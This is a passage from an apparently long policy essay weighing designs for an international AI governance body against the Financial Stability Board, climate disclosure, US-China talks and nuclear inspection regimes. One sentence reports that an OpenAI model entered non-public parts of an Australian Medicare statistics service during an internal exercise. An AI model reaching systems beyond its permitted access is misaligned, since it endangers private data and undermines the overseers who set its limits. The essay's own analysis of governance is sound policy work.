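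A new board could avoid some of this by deciding how it will monitor a rule while drafting it. By contrast, the FSB's July 2025 recommendations on borrowing by non-banks give governments so much choice that, in Quarles's view, the recommendations will be particularly difficult to monitor.

### Who gets a say?

Petrou complains that the FSB avoids bold proposals that might upset a major member. She writes that it identifies serious risks and then recommends more data and more meetings, and that its principles are too lofty to have any practical effect. Her example is that after the crisis it spent much of its time deciding to replace the term "shadow banking" with "nonbank financial intermediation". Her criticism is unfair to the FSB's work on derivatives but close to the truth about securities financing.

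She also objects that the FSB listens mainly to national authorities and global financial companies. She would like it to study how its proposals affect economic growth and people with little access to banks. But she thinks the G20 was right to create the FSB, and she wants to repair it rather than abolish it.

Others object to officials making rules abroad without a mandate from voters. In January 2017 Patrick McHenry, a senior Republican in the US House of Representatives, told the Federal Reserve's chair to stop negotiating financial standards with "global bureaucrats in foreign lands". In late 2024, two Republicans competing to lead the House Financial Services Committee promised to tear down the FSB's work, according to Federal Financial Analytics.

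The delays to Basel III answer much of the criticism that such bodies override democracy in their member countries. American regulators helped negotiate the 2017 rules, but American banks and politicians stopped them from taking effect at home, and the body that set the rules could not make its largest member apply them.

Countries outside the FSB have a stronger complaint, since their banks often have to follow standards their officials had no part in approving. Members can also overlook problems that barely affect them. In 2011 the Basel Committee made a useful correction by relaxing two capital rules, but the rules were already in force. It acted after talks with the World Bank and the World Trade Organization about how the rules affected trade with low-income countries.

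An AI board of 25 jurisdictions would invite the same objection, especially if its standards determined which models people in non-member countries could use. Asking those countries for comments before publishing a standard would help, though they might reasonably want seats too.

### Carney's climate task force

Carney has extended the FSB's methods to a new subject before. In September 2015, as FSB chair, he proposed a task force to help companies tell investors how climate change might affect their business. For example, a flood could destroy a factory, or a carbon tax could make a coal mine worthless. The FSB set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures that December, with Michael Bloomberg as chair. Its members, who wrote the standard, came from the kinds of organizations that would use it, including banks, insurers, accounting firms and other companies.

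In a 2016 lecture excerpted by Mondo Visione, Carney contrasted older hopes for a monetary treaty with enforcement mechanisms with the "more flexible governance of the G20 and the FSB". The task force worked in this flexible way. By June 2017 it had agreed on 11 recommended but voluntary disclosures about companies' governance, strategy, risk management, and measures and targets.

Many companies followed the task force's recommendations, at least in part. The task force used AI to search the reports of more than 1,300 companies and found that 58% made at least five of the 11 disclosures for 2022, up from 18% for 2020, but only 4% made all of them. Companies were least likely to explain whether their strategy would survive different climate scenarios, which is probably what an investor would most want to know. The software could detect whether a company had addressed a topic but could not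 check whether its answer was true.

Voluntary disclosure also prepared the way for laws. New Zealand and Britain made disclosure compulsory for many large companies, and in June 2023 a new international standards board based its climate standard on the 11 recommendations. The task force disbanded that October because others had taken over its work.

The United States, by contrast, retreated from requiring climate disclosure. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule that drew on the task force's recommendations. Republican-led states and business groups challenged it in court, and the SEC suspended it within weeks. After a change of administration, the SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025. The FSB also scaled back its own plans for climate work that year.

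The task force is therefore a good precedent for the modest goal of a common disclosure form. A technology stability board could probably get developers to agree on one within two years, without a treaty. But the climate recommendations were meant to inform investors and did not require any company to cut its emissions. Similarly, a developer could fully disclose a model's dangers and still release it.

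## Would the United States and China take part, and would a binding body do better?

If a developer discloses a danger but plans to release the model anyway, only a government with authority over that developer can stop the release. For most leading developers, that is the US or Chinese government. A technology stability board would therefore depend heavily on two rivals, one of which has spent 2026 arguing against any new international body for AI.

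### What the crisis of 2008 did for the FSB

The leaders who created the FSB in April 2009 all governed countries hurt by the financial crisis. World trade fell by about 12% that year, Germany's economy shrank by more than 5%, and American unemployment reached 10%. Chinese banks held few subprime mortgages, but foreign orders for Chinese goods collapsed, and a senior official in Beijing estimated that 20 million migrant workers had lost their jobs. Every government could see that badly supervised banks in one country had put people out of work in others.

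Each member also got something from the new body. The United States and Britain, where much of the financial crisis had started, wanted other countries to tighten their rules too, so that their own banks would not be at a disadvantage. China, India and Brazil got the seats they had lacked in the Forum. No country had to give up a military advantage, because well-capitalised banks in one country do not threaten its neighbours.

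AI has had no comparable shock. The incidents of summer 2026 harmed a few companies and their users but did not shrink any economy. They still alarmed governments enough to prompt the twenty-country statement at the UN and an agreement between Washington and Beijing to warn each other of serious accidents. That response is much smaller than the one in 2009, but the harm has also been much smaller.

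A real disaster might not bring governments together either. Few people blamed a foreign enemy when Lehman Brothers failed, but if an AI system shut down a country's power grid, the government would first want to know whose model it was and whether somebody had ordered the shutdown. Until it knew, it might treat an accident as an act of war.

### The American refusal

The Trump administration has opposed global governance of AI all year. In February the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as EconoTimes reported. On 1 September, as a two-day G20 meeting opened in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to build new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington was asking other countries not to set up bodies that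 could write rules, rather than offering rules it preferred.

Carney proposed his board less than two weeks later. He may have said "ultimately" because he knew the most important potential member was lobbying against the idea.

On 22 September, the day of the twenty-country statement, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, BNN Bloomberg reported. At the APEC summit on 19 November, he again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He added, however, that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

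Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president may think differently. But a board that waited until then would miss several generations of models.

### China's offer

China has called for an international AI body and would like to host it. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, likely to be based in Shanghai, and President Xi promoted a global AI body at that year's APEC summit in South Korea, as Stan notes. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

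China might support common AI rules without agreeing to let foreigners check its compliance. Accounts of Xi's remarks in July and November mention rules, standards and coordination, but not outside access to Chinese developers' models. China has accepted some scrutiny in finance, including the voluntary FSB review of its climate risks, so it could conceivably accept scrutiny of AI, but its government has given no sign yet that it will.

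A Chinese organisation could also compete with Carney's. The FSB never had a rival, so a country that wanted a say in financial rules knew which body to approach. If one AI body formed around Shanghai and another around Ottawa, London and Berlin, a country such as South Africa might join both and find that their testing standards conflicted.

### The G20 as a sponsor

The FSB got its tasks and much of its influence from the G20. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who thought that the United States had removed much of the substance from the G20's 2026 agenda. The leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December at a resort that Trump's family owns. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) notes that this is the first G20 summit in the United States since 2009, and that local experts expected AI to be a major topic.

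Zachioti (2026) reported in *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20* on 4 December that the IMF and the World Bank had not been invited to the G20 summit. In April 2009, the G20 tripled the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion and asked it to work with the FSB on early warnings. Since the summit's host has left out the existing institutions, it is unlikely to welcome a new one.

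Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and, according to EconoTimes, plans to make AI central to its year and to pursue shared principles and standards. It has the UK AI Security Institute, and the governor of the Bank of England chairs the FSB. A presidency can also commission work, as South Africa did when it asked for the Quarles review. But shared principles and standards do not require a new institution, and the United States could still refuse to agree to one.

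The other G20 members could found a board without the United States, though that board would have no authority over American developers. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the leaders who attended adopted a declaration over American objections.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The Trump administration rejects global governance but has been fairly willing to talk to China. At their summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

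The two governments do not even use the same name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese version keeps "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House had also announced that both sides agreed to use the new term.

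More important, nobody has publicly explained what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

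The same article reports that in June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident. Australia had the most urgent need to know, but it is not part of the channel.

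Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, wanted the talks to go further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share testing methods. Bessent also included pre-release checks of advanced systems in the expected agenda, although China's public summary did not list them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could delay even that.

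After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for AI to stay under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but other countries should probably wait for a text of the agreement before relying on it.

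These talks do some of what Carney wanted, without a board and without Canada. They also suggest that the administration dislikes global institutions more than cooperation itself. If American and Chinese officials developed a common test for hacking ability, other governments could ask to use it.

### Do the rivals share an interest in caution?

In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the limits would strain relations again. The United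 States now wants Chinese AI companies to stay behind, whereas in 2009 it wanted Chinese banks to be sound.

A simple example helps show when rivals would still accept common rules. Suppose two countries can each test their AI models carefully or rush them out. If both are careful, each gets a benefit of 3. A country that rushes alone gains 2 more by getting ahead, and its rival loses 2. Each country that rushes also creates a risk of an accident that would hurt both. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the results for two sizes of the expected loss from such an accident.

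| Expected loss to each country from one country's rush | Both careful | One rushes: result for that country | One rushes: result for its careful rival | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each |
| 3 | 3 each | 2 | −2 | −3 each |

In the first row, each country does better by rushing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if the other rushes. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been cautious. In the second row, each country does better by being cautious whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty to be careful. The better choice changes from rushing to caution when the expected loss exceeds 2, the advantage from getting ahead.

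Expected loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause. If the damage would be 100, the rows correspond to a 1% and a 3% chance of an accident. Two governments with the same goals could therefore behave differently because they disagree about a small probability.

A non-binding body can help with that disagreement by collecting evidence that both sides trust. It can do much less if both governments accept the lower figure, because each then wants the other to promise caution but has a reason to break its own promise if nobody is checking.

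Real governments have more than two options, and private companies make most of the decisions about testing. Some officials may value being ahead for its own sake, which would raise the advantage above 2 and make caution harder. Judging by Bessent's remarks, the American government is near the first row, although his interest in joint testing suggests he takes the risk of accidents seriously.

### A board with all the major powers

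A board modelled on the FSB would include the United States, China, the EU, India and perhaps twenty other members. It could compare incidents from every leading developer and agree on tests for all of them. It would also give countries without a developer of their own a say.

A board of this kind would need American consent to start, and probably again for every decision, so it might spend years on uncontroversial subjects such as vocabulary and training courses. That work has some value, because it helps in a crisis if officials already know whom to call.

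If the United States stayed out, the board would still include China, which has some of the leading developers. But China would be very unlikely to submit its companies to tests that their American competitors could skip. The board could keep monitoring publicly available models and helping its members prepare for outages.

### A US-led body with China in it

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, lists the body's main jobs as developing safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks and coordinating policy on high-risk deployments. Supporters hoped that including China would reduce the danger of an uncontrolled race and keep communication open when relations were bad.

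In theory, this version is the strongest because it starts with the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. If both required a test before release, the requirement would cover nearly every frontier model. Two governments could also negotiate faster than twenty-five.

The difficulty with OpenAI's suggestion is that the United States would lead the body. China has proposed its own organisation, based in a Chinese city, and is unlikely to accept a junior place in an American one. Trump rejected global control of AI four months after OpenAI made its suggestion, so the United States is unwilling as well. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since American rules that applied to Chinese companies would restrain some of its cheaper competitors. That gives Beijing a reason to distrust the idea, though it does not make the idea wrong.

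Other countries may also dislike a body limited to the United States and China. The Financial Stability Forum lost support because it excluded so many countries, and a two-country body would leave out the places where most of the models' users live.

### Middle powers on their own

Middle powers are countries with some influence, but less than the United States or China. Carney has argued since his speech at Davos in January that they should form different coalitions for different issues, which he calls "variable geometry". Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Ontario, applies the idea to AI in *Carney’s Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age* (2026). Daley writes that a country cannot solve its dependence on foreign chips with the same partners it needs for model safety.

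Carney also recognizes that flexible coalitions can become a series of deals, with standards "shaped by whoever owns the compute". He would therefore keep some rules the same in every coalition, including honest procurement, open subsidies and security standards for critical infrastructure.

The twenty signatories of September look like the start of such a coalition, judging by the countries BNN Bloomberg names, which also include Finland and Ireland. They could do a good deal about dependence, the problem Carney raised in June. Without needing US permission, they could keep shared computing power for hospitals, agree on how quickly a public service must be able to switch models, and bargain jointly with developers for advance notice of a shutdown.

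A coalition without the United States and China would have less influence over dangerous capabilities, because its members have little authority over the companies that create them. Its best tool would be restricting access to its markets. Suppose the coalition provides a quarter of a developer's $2 billion monthly revenue and requires 30 days of testing before a model goes on sale there. The developer would lose at most $500 million by releasing the model elsewhere immediately and waiting to sell it in the coalition's market. By the time the test is finished, people in other countries will have been using the model for a month, and some of them may be attacking computers in the coalition.

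The coalition could instead refuse any model that had gone on sale elsewhere without passing the test. The developer would then have to test first or lose the coalition's whole market. But the coalition's own companies would lose the model too, and they might complain before the developer gave in. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies, so the coalition would also have to expect retaliation.

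The coalition's members have some leverage over hardware. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But its exports already follow restrictions that the Netherlands agreed with the United States, and restricting them to put pressure on American developers would be a very different step.

### Models that anyone can download

All three groups would have trouble with open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies such as Moonshot publish many of the strongest ones.

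Suppose a board persuades its members' developers to keep a very capable hacking model away from the public, and six months later a company outside the board publishes a model that is just as good. The six-month delay can do a lot of good, but only if banks and software companies use it, and an early version of the model, to find and repair their weaknesses.

A rule about publishing weights would therefore have to apply where the developer is, and before publication. If the board included China, this rule would be one of the hardest to negotiate. Open models spread Chinese technology in countries that cannot afford American services, so Beijing would lose influence as well as revenue by agreeing to it. In return, it might ask for easier access to American chips, which Washington has just made harder to get.

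### Separating the jobs

How much binding power an AI body needs depends on its tasks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, groups the possible tasks into four institutions, each with models in other fields. The last column of the table is an inference from the FSB's experience.

| Institution | Main task | Existing models | Could it work without binding powers? |
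|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel | Yes, if experts can get enough evidence |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency, nuclear inspectors, the Financial Action Task Force | Yes for standards and advice; doubtful for monitoring |
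| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | The vaccine alliance Gavi | Yes, but it needs money |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out joint safety research | The physics laboratory CERN | Yes, if developers share their models |

Carney's board would fall mostly in the second row, where cooperation is uneven, as it has been at the FSB. Countries often accept advice on standards from a body without powers, but most FSB members still do not send all the data they promised on securities financing. An AI body that had to verify what happens inside a rival's laboratories would face far greater resistance.

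### Inspectors on the nuclear model

The best-known body with inspectors is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal secret work. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a bomb.

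Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, called in June 2026 for rules on AI in the style of nuclear non-proliferation. For AI, advanced chips are the nearest thing to plutonium, since training a frontier model takes many of them in one place, or in several linked places. The number is easy to estimate:

**chips needed = training compute ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)**

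Training a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, if each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A government would struggle to hide that from anyone with access to satellite images and electricity records. But if chips were ten times as fast, the developer would need only 3,200, which could fit in an ordinary-looking building.

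Checking what a data centre is used for is also harder than finding it. Uranium for a power station normally contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, while a weapon needs around 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. But the same AI chips can train a model to read medical scans or to attack a power grid, and both jobs look alike from outside. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could check whether the snapshots matched it. This would require governments to know where the chips are and companies to accept monitoring on their machines.

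The nuclear bargain has a more political drawback as a model, because it requires inspections of countries that gave up nuclear weapons but lets the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open. Under an exact copy for AI, inspectors might examine Brazil and Canada thoroughly and leave most American and Chinese laboratories alone. Non-proliferation aims to limit how many countries have nuclear weapons, but much of the danger from AI begins with the companies that already have the most capable models.

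Arms control between rivals is a closer precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles and posted inspectors outside each other's factories. The two countries were much more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. But inspectors could count missiles, and both sides had already built as many as they needed. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

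### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed using trade restrictions to enforce AI standards. An International AI Organisation would set minimum standards for how governments regulate their AI developers, check whether each government met them, and certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop selling advanced chips to uncertified countries.

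Aviation shows that this can work. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its laws, hired more inspectors, and regained the top rating in September 2023.

The organisation would review national regulators, as the FSB's peer reviewers do, and leave laboratory inspections to them. A country left uncertified after a bad report would lose customers, whereas an FSB member receives only a letter.

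Whether other countries took part would depend on who joined first. If the United States and the EU were both members, few others would risk staying out. If the United States refused, the members would have to block American products or admit that the rule did not apply to the largest offender. Mexico had to satisfy American aviation regulators because it needed flights to the United States, but the United States has much less need for Canadian certification.

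The import ban would also become harder to define each year. Once factories use AI to design parts and farmers use it to plan their harvests, almost every product will have some AI in its supply chain. A ban narrow enough to allow ordinary trade would then be easy to avoid. Trager and colleagues also limited their plan to civilian AI, which makes agreement more likely but leaves out models that governments train for their armed forces.

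### More force needs more consent

The three designs differ mainly in what they could do when a government said no.

| Design | Response to a refusal | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Board like the FSB | Publish the refusal, send a letter, keep talking | Agreement between ministries and a small staff |
| Certification | Refuse the certificate, after which members restrict trade | A clear standard, trusted reviewers and enough members to make exclusion costly |
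| Inspectors like the IAEA's | Report the country to a higher body that can impose sanctions | A treaty, reliable records of chips and access to data centres |

Even the IAEA, in the last row, depends on other governments to decide how to act on its inspectors' warnings. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

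A treaty is also much harder to conclude. In the United States, it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, finished in 1996, is stricter than anything the FSB has written, but it has never taken effect because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, but countries have agreed to share measurements through its monitoring network. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs the network's more than 300 stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

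### Should a soft body come first?

The ozone agreements offer some support for starting with a body that has no binding powers. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol added binding limits and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The negotiators could move fast because they already had a forum and shared evidence, and knew each other.

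A non-binding AI board could prepare in the same way by agreeing on tests, training reviewers and keeping a record of incidents. Governments would then have a draft agreement ready when a shock made them willing to sign. The board might also improve the evidence enough to persuade a sceptical government that the risk was 3% rather than 1%.

The case against a weak board begins with the Financial Stability Forum, which met for nine years before Lehman Brothers failed. Governments that wanted to look responsible could point to it, and a weak AI board might give them the same excuse. Developers could tell legislators to wait for the board's next report, and the few people who know how to test a frontier model would spend their time on voluntary standards. Being ahead in AI also has no substitute, unlike the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted.

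Stronger rules would also come too late if the first shock were something that nobody could undo, such as an engineered virus.

Still, a binding body is not a realistic option in 2026. The United States refuses to join one, China has not offered to open its laboratories, and nobody has yet shown that inspectors could verify what a data centre is doing. The alternative to a non-binding board is therefore probably no board, only continued talks between Washington and Beijing.

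The founders could reduce the danger of delay by writing some decisions into the board's founding text. They could include the twenty governments' idea of emergency meetings at certain capability thresholds, naming the thresholds in advance and requiring members to meet within days. They could also set a date, perhaps two years after the board is set up, for members to vote publicly on compulsory testing. Members could vote no, but they would have to explain why.
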